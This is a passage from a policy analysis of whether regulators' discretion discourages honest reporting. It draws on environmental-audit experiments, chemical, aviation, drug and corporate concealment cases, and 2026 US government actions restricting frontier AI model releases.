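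The study is evidence for discretion only over whom to inspect, while the worry about AI licensing is mostly about discretion over what happens after a developer reports. A law could allow the first kind without the second, for example by letting inspectors visit any AI developer they suspect while published rules fix which safeguards follow from each finding. In the earlier reporting condition, well-chosen visits raise p, the chance of discovering a concealed result, at the companies most likely to have one. They don't necessarily raise R, the loss from reporting honestly.

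Inspections can discourage candor if the regulator chooses its targets from the companies' own reports. A developer that admitted to one alarming capability might get ten visits a year while a less candid rival got none. Kaplow and Shavell's advice to look hardest at those who report the least harm would avoid this, but the regulator would need outside information, such as retests or warnings from staff, to tell whether a reassuring report was accurate.

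Random checks worked much better in the audit experiment than in this one, probably because they had different targets. An auditor usually worked at several factories, so re-checking a fifth of its readings gave a fair measure of its honesty, and it couldn't know which readings would be re-checked. Random inspections had to find a small number of extreme polluters by chance. A regulator with limited staff might therefore check evaluators at random but use its judgement to decide which developers to investigate.

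Neither experiment varied the regulator's discretion over penalties. However, the record of Gujarat's regulator shows that officials with such discretion can be fairly predictable, since the worst polluters were much more likely to face closure. The majority in *Lakewood* accepted well-established practice as a limit on an official for a similar reason. Factories in Gujarat could learn the regulator's habits from thousands of inspections, whereas an AI regulator has carried out almost none.

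### Self-reported violations in Norway

In an experiment by Norway's environmental agency, companies checked themselves, which is closer to an AI developer's position than the arrangement in Gujarat, where an auditor reported on the factory to the regulator. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2013) used the experiment to study self-reporting, the frequency of the agency's audits and the effect of being audited.

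The agency found more violations when it audited companies on site than the companies reported in their own audits. Telle concludes that companies under-reported. In the 2012 version of the paper, he called their reporting "evasive", but such a gap alone doesn't show intent. A company can miss a violation because its staff looked carelessly or didn't understand the rule. A regulator comparing its own test of an AI model with the developer's would face the same ambiguity.

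The agency also told some companies that it would audit more often. This had no effect on their compliance, but an actual audit substantially raised a company's later compliance.

In theory, the announcement should have worked. Perhaps the companies didn't believe it, or the managers who read it couldn't fix the problem. Gujarat's auditors also seemed to become more careful after someone re-checked their work. Both results suggest that p in the reporting condition is a belief a company forms from experience, and that a power to inspect AI developers may do little until the regulator uses it.

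Telle describes the experiment as small, so it could have missed a modest effect of the announcement. It also measured whether companies complied after an announcement or an audit, not whether they reported more honestly, and a company that fixes its violations has less to report.

### From factories to frontier models

Random assignment makes these experiments valuable. Factories that volunteer for strict auditors are probably cleaner to begin with, and inspectors visit dirty factories more often, so simple comparisons would be misleading. Any before-and-after study of AI developers will have this problem.

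Gujarat's regulator comes closest to a licensor. Factories there operate under an environmental consent, and about one in ten in the audit sample had lost its power or water at least once in the year before the experiment. But the factories were already running, not waiting for permission to sell a new product. They were also small businesses, with less than about $2 million in capital investment, while a frontier developer may depend on one model for much of its revenue. A fixed fee and a modest bonus changed what auditors reported in Gujarat, but they might not be enough when a single report could delay a release worth billions.

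Measurement is probably the larger difference. The engineering colleges could check an auditor's accuracy by repeating its measurements at the same outlet with the same equipment and procedures. With an AI model, a second tester may get a higher score only because it was better at eliciting the model's capabilities. Paying evaluators for accuracy requires an agreed right answer, which doesn't yet exist for many dangerous capabilities. Until it does, re-checks would be better at catching a tester that skipped or invented results than one that didn't try very hard.

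A laboratory game could isolate the effect of discretion. Senders would first decide whether to pay to learn how dangerous their product was, and then whether to tell a receiver who could block it. Some receivers would have to follow a published rule, while others could decide as they liked. The experimenters would need to set the rule so that both groups blocked equally often. If senders facing the second group still chose to learn the danger less often, the cause would be the receivers' discretion rather than how often they blocked. The results might not apply to a company with a year's revenue at stake, since the players would be risking only small sums.

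## Reporting records and concealment cases in other regulated industries

The evidence in this section comes from comparing records, because nobody has randomly assigned companies to lenient and severe regulators. Governments sometimes change the rules on reporting, and the reports that follow can show how much was missing before, as happened with chemicals in the United States and aviation in Denmark. With antidepressants, researchers could compare what drug companies gave their regulator with what the public saw.

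### Overdue studies on toxic chemicals

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act resembles the duty in Representative Moran's AI bill. A company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk must tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately. The section doesn't require the company to run any tests.

By 1991 the EPA knew from enforcement cases that companies were not reporting everything they should. Its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) describes companies that had found serious health effects but wrongly dismissed them after weighing them against other evidence. The agency wanted companies to report tumours in laboratory animals immediately, even if the company believed that nobody was exposed to the chemical.

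Companies replied that the agency had changed its reading of the law, which the agency denied. They also said its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The second complaint makes sense in theory, because the law allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day and a company that should have submitted a study years earlier was already in violation. A company that never searched its files would find no violations to report, much as an AI developer that avoids a test finds no dangerous capability to report.

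In February 1991 EPA offered fixed penalties to companies that agreed to search their files and hand over anything reportable. A company would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million. EPA said it wanted companies to be able to work out their liability before they decided whether to join. It also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out.

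Suppose the ordinary penalty for one overdue animal study was $100,000, whether the company confessed or the agency caught it. A company that cared only about money would never confess, because hiding the study would always cost it less on average. If confessing cost only $6,000, the company would confess if it saw more than a 6% chance of being caught. The cap made the offer better still for the worst offenders, because a company reached it with its 167th animal study and paid nothing more for reporting others.

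EPA first required companies to agree that every study they submitted was a violation. In April it changed the terms so that companies neither admitted nor denied this. The change probably mattered to their lawyers, since an injured worker could have used an admission in court.

Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies, by the agency's later count. Many may not have been very alarming. A company that wrongly left out a study still risked the full penalty, so it made sense to pay $6,000 to submit a doubtful one, and companies that had reached the cap could submit everything without paying more. The search also missed some information. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in civil penalties to settle charges that it had withheld information, some of it dating from 1981, about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon.

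The agency had weak licensing power. It could restrict chemicals already on the market, but according to GAO's 1994 report *Toxic Substances Control Act*, the legal standards were so high that they usually discouraged it from doing so. Companies withheld thousands of studies from the agency even though it rarely banned anything. Their main difficulties seem to have been the fines for late reporting and a reporting standard that they interpreted differently from the agency, which published a reporting guide in 1991. This case weakens the argument that companies will report candidly simply because a regulator can't block their products.

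The programme gives some support to the worry about discretion, because it replaced an uncertain penalty with a published one. But it also made the penalty much smaller, and nobody can tell from the number of studies which change mattered more.

### Danish pilots and air traffic controllers

Danish pilots used to send the Civil Aviation Administration voluntary reports of irregular events that hadn't caused an accident. They had no protection if a report reached the press or showed that they had broken the rules. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal the reports' contents. According to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority additional information.

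This is quite good evidence of suppression, although it compares only two years. The main change was in who could read the reports, and flying is unlikely to have become twice as safe.

In 2000 the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television what kept his members from reporting. Parliament then changed the law unanimously, and the new system began in August 2001. Denmark described it in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the UN's aviation agency. The law made three changes:

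- People in aviation had to report, and failing to do so became illegal.
- Officials could use the reports only to analyse and improve safety, and broke the law if they disclosed them.
- The authorities could not prosecute someone on the basis of that person's own report.

Reports from pilots rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, about 69% from flight operations and 24% from air traffic control. The numbers didn't drop after the campaign to explain the law ended. Christensen counted 20,722 reports by March 2007, or about 3,700 a year.

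The increase in pilots' reports may have been mostly a recovery from an earlier fall. If reports had stayed at the 1998 level until the law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them to about 88% of the 1996 level. This is a rough guess because the authority gave no baseline year.

The change was much larger in air traffic control. Naviair, the company that runs it, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 in the year before, according to a guide by GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. Most of this often-quoted increase came from kinds of reports that controllers hadn't been sending in at all. Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, according to the same guide. If these incidents were about as common in both years, controllers had been reporting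 roughly a third of them.

Denmark introduced the duty, the secrecy and the immunity together, so we can't tell from the increase in reports how much each one contributed. The fall in reports after 1997 suggests secrecy was important. Controllers asked about both confidentiality and punishment when Naviair briefed them on the new system.

Reporters received immunity only if they filed within 72 hours, and it did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. The authority could still fix the problems it learned about. Reports of runway incursions, where an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway without permission, led it to start a safety campaign in late 2002. It counted 52 incursions by private pilots in 2003 and 9 in 2006. The total number of reports held steady, so the drop probably reflects fewer incursions rather than less reporting.

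The Danish law addressed the fears of individuals. A controller who reports a near miss worries about losing his job or licence, and perhaps about being taken to court. Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*, adds that people in aviation may keep quiet because they expect to look unprofessional or to annoy those in authority, which immunity from prosecution doesn't change. An AI company is more likely to worry about the fix itself, which may stop it from selling the model, and the Danish law never promised protection from that kind of consequence.

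The EU adopted similar reporting rules in 2003 and replaced them with a regulation in 2014. A European Commission (2020) review found that the regulation had increased the number and quality of reports, though the Commission was judging a law it had proposed.

### A director with too much discretion

New Zealand tried to get the same result without changing its law. From about 2000, its Civil Aviation Authority's policy was to take enforcement action only against reckless behaviour and to respond to honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness with retraining or a warning.

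The Civil Aviation Act still made carelessness an offence, so the policy depended on how the authority's director chose to use his powers. According to the GAIN Working Group E report, the authority did not think it could fully convince pilots and airlines that he would always be lenient. It believed this was why many of them hesitated to report safety failures, and it wanted Parliament to amend the Act.

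Of the aviation examples, this one most closely matches the claim that discretion suppresses reporting. The officials had good intentions and a stated policy, but they still thought people wouldn't rely on it. However, the evidence is the authority's own impression, not counts of reports, and the authority had a reason to blame the statute.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority made the narrower promise that it would not normally prosecute someone for an inadvertent breach it had learned of only from a report, unless the person had been grossly negligent. It could still act against the person's licence on safety grounds. The policy separates punishing people for what they admit from deciding whether they should keep flying.

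### Antidepressant trials

A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one of the world's most powerful licensors, to sell a new medicine in the United States. If the power to refuse permission always stopped companies from reporting bad results, the FDA's files would contain few failed trials.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, collected the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, each comparing a drug with a placebo. The researchers then searched for the same trials in medical journals and asked the companies about any they couldn't find.

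| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable (12) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA had seen 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive. A doctor who read the journals would have seen 51, 48 of them apparently positive. The missing and repackaged trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were, with an average benefit over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, compared with 0.31 across all the FDA's data.

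The 11 trials "published as if positive" show how a company can soften a result without inventing anything. Each trial had failed on the main outcome that the researchers had chosen beforehand, and the published article presented a different, favourable result in its place. Nine articles left out the failed outcome, and two gave it less prominence.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Journal editors prefer positive results, so some of the gap may not be the companies' fault. But editors are a less likely explanation for articles that replaced the main outcome.

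### Why the regulator had the bad results

The FDA received the results of the failed trials because it knew about the trials before anyone knew how they would turn out. Turner (2004), who had reviewed psychiatric drugs at the agency, explains the procedure in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*.

1. Before starting a US trial that it intends to use in an application, the company sends the FDA a protocol. It states how the company will run the trial and analyse the data.
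2. When the company applies for approval, it must report the results using the methods in the protocol.
3. The company also hands over raw data, and the FDA's statisticians often repeat the analysis.

The FDA has a list of trials, so a missing result is obvious. This solves the problem in Dye's model, where an outsider can't tell whether a company has no result or is hiding one. The fixed protocol also makes it hard for the company to choose a more flattering outcome afterwards.

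A review article stated that controlled-release paroxetine, sold as Paxil CR, had worked in three well-designed studies of panic disorder. But the FDA's statistician had looked at the same three studies and found that one was strongly positive, one failed on its main analysis and showed a benefit only on a secondary one, and one was clearly negative.

The power to refuse permission seems to be essential to getting companies to register their trials. Congress also authorised a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 1997. Turner cites a study of 127 cancer trials that should have been entered there, which found that drug companies had entered only 48%. A company could ignore the public register and still sell its drug, but its application for approval depended on trials registered with the FDA.

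FDA drug approval is the best real example of the argument that a licensor gets more honest reports because it has more to give. It also discourages companies from avoiding tests, because a company that runs no trials gets no approval. The FDA used considerable judgement in deciding whether to approve drugs, and its files still contained the failed trials.

The antidepressant comparison may not apply well to dangerous AI capabilities. A failed trial usually did little harm to an antidepressant's maker, because the company could report it and make up for it with a success elsewhere. The FDA approved all 12 drugs even though nearly half of their trials weren't positive. But ten reassuring tests don't offset one that shows a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The comparison also concerns whether drugs work, not whether they harm people, and it leaves out drugs that the FDA never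 approved.

Registration with the FDA also covers only the trials that a company wants to use. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had hidden data on antidepressants in children. Turner found no FDA review of paroxetine for depressed children on the agency's website, and thought the company might never have applied to sell it for that use.

The public record has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. Journals had published 47% of the negative trials in a way that matched the FDA's verdict, up from 11% for the older drugs. Medical journals had begun to require trial registration in 2005, and in 2007 Congress had required companies to report results. The new rules probably helped, but the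 newer drugs had only 15 negative trials, and the newer trials were also about three times as large.

Companies can still obscure a failed trial by publishing its results only pooled with those of successful trials, the practice named in the title of *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*. An AI developer could do something similar by reporting only an average over many tests.

### Three companies that misled their regulators

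The other kind of evidence comes from companies that hid something from an authority that could stop or burden their product. The cases below involve a Japanese power company, an aircraft manufacturer and a developer of self-driving cars. Investigators wrote long reports on all three, which provide some evidence of why people kept quiet.

We know about these three cases because the concealment failed, so we can't tell from them how often companies conceal things. Successful concealment may also look quite different. Two of the cases came to light after somebody was badly hurt, and waiting for injuries is a poor way to detect concealment when the risks are catastrophic.

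### Cracks in Japanese reactors

In July 2000 an American inspector who had worked for General Electric wrote to the Japanese government. At Fukushima Daiichi he had found cracks in a reactor's steam dryer, which removes water from the steam before it reaches the turbine. The reactor's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had not properly reported the cracks.

During the two-year investigation, officials gave TEPCO information that identified the inspector, which is unlikely to have encouraged others to report. On 29 August 2002, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency announced 29 suspected cases of false inspection records at three TEPCO power stations, going back to the 1980s. Staff had hidden cracks or altered records of when they found and repaired them. Some of the cracks were in core shrouds, the steel cylinders that surround the fuel.

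TEPCO's own inquiry, published in September 2002, found that its engineers had believed the cracks were not dangerous. They were under pressure to restart reactors on schedule and feared that reporting the cracks would lead to a long shutdown while the company explained the problem to officials. The rules on what to report were also unclear to them.

The fear was reasonable, because Japan had technical standards for reactor parts but none for how large a crack could be before an operator had to repair it. American plants already used rules for calculating whether a cracked part could safely stay in service. Without such rules, a Japanese engineer who found a small crack could either report it and wait for officials to decide what it meant, or say nothing.

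TEPCO's chairman and president resigned. Investigators then found that the company had also cheated on leak tests of a reactor's containment building by pumping in air. The government ordered that reactor, Fukushima Daiichi 1, to stay shut for a year. By April 2003 all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were out of service for inspections, so the concealment led to a far larger shutdown than honest reports of the cracks would probably have caused.

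In October 2003, Japan introduced rules that let operators assess cracks and keep running if the cracked part would remain strong enough. This suggests that the government accepted the engineers' complaint about the missing standard, but not their response to it.

Of the three cases, TEPCO best supports the claim that discretion suppresses reporting. The engineers could not predict what would follow from an honest report, and they expected the worst. But a published rule that required a shutdown for every crack would have given them the same reason to hide cracks. They needed a clear rule that tolerated small cracks.

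Detection was also weak because the government depended on the company's own inspections. Some incidents remained hidden even after the resignations of 2002. In late 2006 the agency told Japan's power companies to search their records for past misconduct. TEPCO then disclosed that in 1978 control rods had slipped out of place at Fukushima Daiichi 3 and started an unplanned nuclear chain reaction, an incident it had concealed for more than 28 years.

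### Boeing and the cost of a simulator

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. The company added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the aircraft and decide how much training pilots of older 737s needed to fly it.

Training mattered commercially because airlines would save the cost of flight simulator sessions if pilots could learn the differences on a computer. A September 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training.

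In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed to computer-based training for pilots, on the understanding that MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. But Boeing had extended the software to much lower speeds, including those just after take-off. In November 2016 two Boeing technical pilots, who dealt with the FAA on training, realised this and did not tell the FAA group deciding what training to require. The group published its final report in July 2017 without mentioning MCAS, so the software was also missing from pilots' manuals and training.

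The FAA group learned the truth after a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. MCAS had pushed the nose down in both crashes, which killed 346 people in total. Governments around the world then grounded the aircraft. The FAA kept it grounded for 20 months and required simulator training before pilots could fly it again.

Boeing admitted the deception in an agreement with the US Justice Department in January 2021 and accepted total payments of more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2022, a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only employee the government prosecuted. The Justice Department later accused Boeing of breaching the agreement. After a new settlement in 2025, a judge dismissed the criminal charge that November.

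The $2.5 billion included a criminal fine of $243.6 million, which was Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. That estimate is a rare figure for R, the loss from an honest report. If the fine equals R and the regulator also imposes the simulator requirement after discovery, concealment has a lower expected cost than reporting whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. The crashes cost Boeing far more than the fine, but an employee who doesn't expect a crash won't count that loss when deciding whether to report.

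Boeing had told the FAA officials who certified the aircraft that MCAS would work at lower speeds, but it misled the officials who decided on training. The prospect of a more expensive training requirement was enough to make Boeing mislead them, without any threat of a ban. The certification officials may simply have been harder to mislead, since they saw more of the engineering.

The problem was that Boeing expected the FAA to require an expensive level of training, and the officials depended on Boeing's own pilots for the facts. Discretion seems to have mattered less, because the FAA had defined the levels of training and Boeing understood fairly well what each would cost.

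### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to operate the cars and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Each agency could suspend the permits it issued. In August 2023, after one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, and the company did.

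On the night of 2 October, a driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials the next day. More than 100 employees, including senior managers, already knew about the dragging, according to a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's representatives didn't mention it in the meetings. The company meant to let its video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging.

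The Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. It heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full recording and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

The law firm found no plan to deceive the regulators. It described managers who saw officials as opponents and were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision. The firm was working for Cruise, so its view of the motive deserves some caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

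The fines were tiny compared with the loss of the permits. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the road safety agency, $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $500,000 under that agreement. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Cruise's licensors had wide discretion, and the company had recently seen one of them react to a crash. This plausibly made its staff less candid, but the investigation pointed more to public relations and a poor relationship with officials. Unclear rules don't explain the omission, because nobody could have thought that dragging an injured woman was too minor to mention. Detection was much better than in the other two cases. There was a recording, several agencies were comparing information, and the truth came out within days.

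If 100 employees each had an independent 2% chance of exposing the secret, the chance that at least one would do so was 87%. But the department's first warning came from another agency. Sending the same evidence to several recipients may therefore protect against concealment better than relying on staff to report it.

The department said it suspended Cruise's permits because the company had misrepresented safety information and because its cars were not safe enough to drive on public roads. The second reason would have applied even if Cruise had described the dragging in its first phone call, so we can't tell from this case whether an honest account would have saved the permits. Another robotaxi company reading the order could conclude that it should tell officials everything, or that it would lose its permit after a bad enough crash whatever it told them.

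## The informal approval of US frontier models in 2026

No statute expressly gives the US government the power to approve AI models, but in summer 2026 it decided when the public could use two of the most capable ones, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It used an export control letter in one case and a request in the other, weeks after the president had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing.

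### A voluntary order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and said that it was too good at finding security flaws to release to everyone. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, largely in response. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things:

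1. Build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide when a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. Design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early.

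The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public launch could be even later. Some summaries get this wrong. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the period as 30 days before general release.

The order requests access to the model and doesn't mention the developer's own test results, but a company that joins may still have to discuss them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that participants will face more probing questions on topics including their red-teaming. The benchmark tests only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might not count as covered.

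Section 3 of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits what officials can do under Section 3, but not under their other powers. Section 5 preserves each agency's existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's export controls, and states that nobody can enforce the order in court. A developer therefore could not have relied on the disclaimer in Section 3 when Commerce acted ten days later.

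### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Anthropic gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without strict safeguards on biology and hacking. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards.

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it disabled both models for everyone.

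Legally, the letter required an export licence before any foreign person could use the models, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. It reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules about foreign military-intelligence users. The Commerce Department did not publish the letter.

A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the shutdown at 19 days. Other accounts give 18, probably because the order arrived late in the day.

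A suspension of this length is expensive. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If that period lasted four months, a 19-day shutdown would use up about 16% of it.

### Two accounts of 12 June

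Most of what we know about that Friday comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic, who spoke to Axios, Politico and the *Financial Times*. The blogger thezvi quotes these reports at length in *The Once And Future Fable #2* and mostly believes Anthropic. Both sides have an interest in how the story is told. They disagree about most of what happened, but they agree that officials wanted the models withdrawn before there was any order, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to senior officials that afternoon without agreeing to withdraw them.

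| | Government officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the directive** | They tried to get Anthropic to pause the release | Anthropic told the government several times about the 9 June launch, and nobody objected |
| **Time to respond** | They spent hours "begging" the company to work with them | The company had 90 minutes |
| **The evidence** | Amazon's report showed a way to reach capabilities that threatened national security | Officials gave no details of the threat; the jailbreak was narrow, and other public models could do the same things |
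| **Anthropic's response** | It showed a "lack of seriousness" and was overconfident | It immediately asked for specifics so that it could fix the problem |
| **The order itself** | A last resort | Probably a misunderstanding, and not a transparent, fair or clear process |

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the order. According to contemporary summaries, he said Anthropic was responsible for fixing the flaw but had refused, and that the government would lift the restriction once the company fixed it. He denied any link to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Another official gave Axios a different reason, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said Fable had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security.

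Anthropic could have ended the suspension with a repair if Sacks was right, but not if the other official was. Fable came back within three weeks with new safeguards, which is consistent with either explanation.

The White House also said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. That concern was about who had access to the model and was unrelated to Amazon's report.

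The government's concern was reasonable. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too risky for public release without safeguards. If people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, they could use much the same abilities. Anthropic's argument that other models could produce the same output doesn't fully resolve the concern, because a jailbreak that produces harmless output in a demonstration might produce something worse for an attacker.

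Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It said that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

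Some security specialists agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents, though Anthropic had reportedly enlisted her help. Security executives at firms including Adobe and Zoom signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions.

Public accounts of the decision mention cabinet members and White House staff but no technical evaluators. The classified benchmark wasn't due until August, so the officials had no agreed threshold to apply, even a secret one. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the officials were worried about the model or wanted to hurt a company they were already fighting in court.

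### What set off the directive

The sequence of events doesn't fit very well with the view that the government was punishing Anthropic for being open about its models, which some commentators stated and the June Effective Altruism Forum post suggested. When Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, the government responded with a voluntary scheme. Anthropic warned at Fable's launch that some jailbreaks would work, and its documentation described a substantial one that the British institute had found. Officials let the launch go ahead, then acted within a day of hearing from Amazon and at least five other companies.

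The directive therefore followed a third party's report about safeguards on a model already on sale, not a capability report from the model's developer. Skipping its own tests would not have protected a developer from the directive, because Amazon would have found the weakness anyway.

But Anthropic's openness probably did make its position worse. It had said publicly that the unguarded model was too dangerous to release, so a flaw in the safeguards looked like a national security problem. Officials might have treated the same flaw in a less candid developer's model as an ordinary bug. Other developers could conclude that they should say less about capabilities, even if nobody in the government meant to punish candour.

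### OpenAI's limited preview

GPT-5.6 attracted less outrage than Fable, but its case is closer to what worries people about discretionary licensing. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. Officials then asked it to hold back, and on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

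These statements appear in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration. The think tank argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It thinks OpenAI agreed partly because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before. This inference rests on the timing but is fairly safe. OpenAI received only a request, as did the book distributor in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*.

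In this case a developer disclosed what its model could do, and a restriction followed. Nobody has published whether anything in the preview concerned officials, or what it was. They might have requested the same delay for any model that capable, in which case a vaguer preview wouldn't have helped OpenAI.

The delay was also fairly mild, since two weeks of limited release hurt a developer less than 18 or 19 days with no product, and OpenAI avoided a public fight. A company comparing the two cases might decide to cooperate early. But Anthropic had also notified the government and let it test the safeguards. The clearest difference is that OpenAI did what officials asked and Anthropic didn't, so companies may conclude that obeying officials matters more than being candid with them.

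### Evaluators who stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, had been testing models and publishing some of its results. Days after the executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. Hyperdimensional mentions a reported stop-work order that kept CAISI staff from communicating with other agencies for much of this period. Both sources repeat other people's reporting, and neither cites a written instruction.

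CAISI did make some of its work public. In July it judged a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be about as good overall as an American model released six months earlier, according to the National Law Review. In October it issued voluntary advice with the NSA and CISA on handling incidents during training and testing. The recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

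By November, however, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. "Super intelligence" had also replaced "AI" in its name. Two former officials said that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

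This matters for honest reporting because a second test is one of the few ways to catch a weak first one. The government may still be privately comparing developers' claims with its own results, but outsiders can no longer make that comparison, so a developer has less reason to fear embarrassment if its tests were poor.

### The secret framework

On 3 August the White House said that the voluntary framework was complete, but declined to publish it. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that the government had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Most open-source developers had not seen one, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). By September a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for the framework to be published.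 In mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still couldn't establish which models the framework covered or who had access to the text.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October, four agencies withheld all of a further 30 records. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the government's list of them, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. One exemption the government claimed for that document covers classified information, which is hard to reconcile with Constantin's report unless only parts of it are classified. Protect Democracy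 had also asked for records showing the framework's legal authority.

The three companies that saw the draft presumably know more than the public about when a review begins, so discretion may worry them less than outsiders might think. Smaller developers have to guess when a review begins, but even the large companies can't rely on an unpublished, voluntary text as they could on a published rule. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified.

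### A turn towards self-policing

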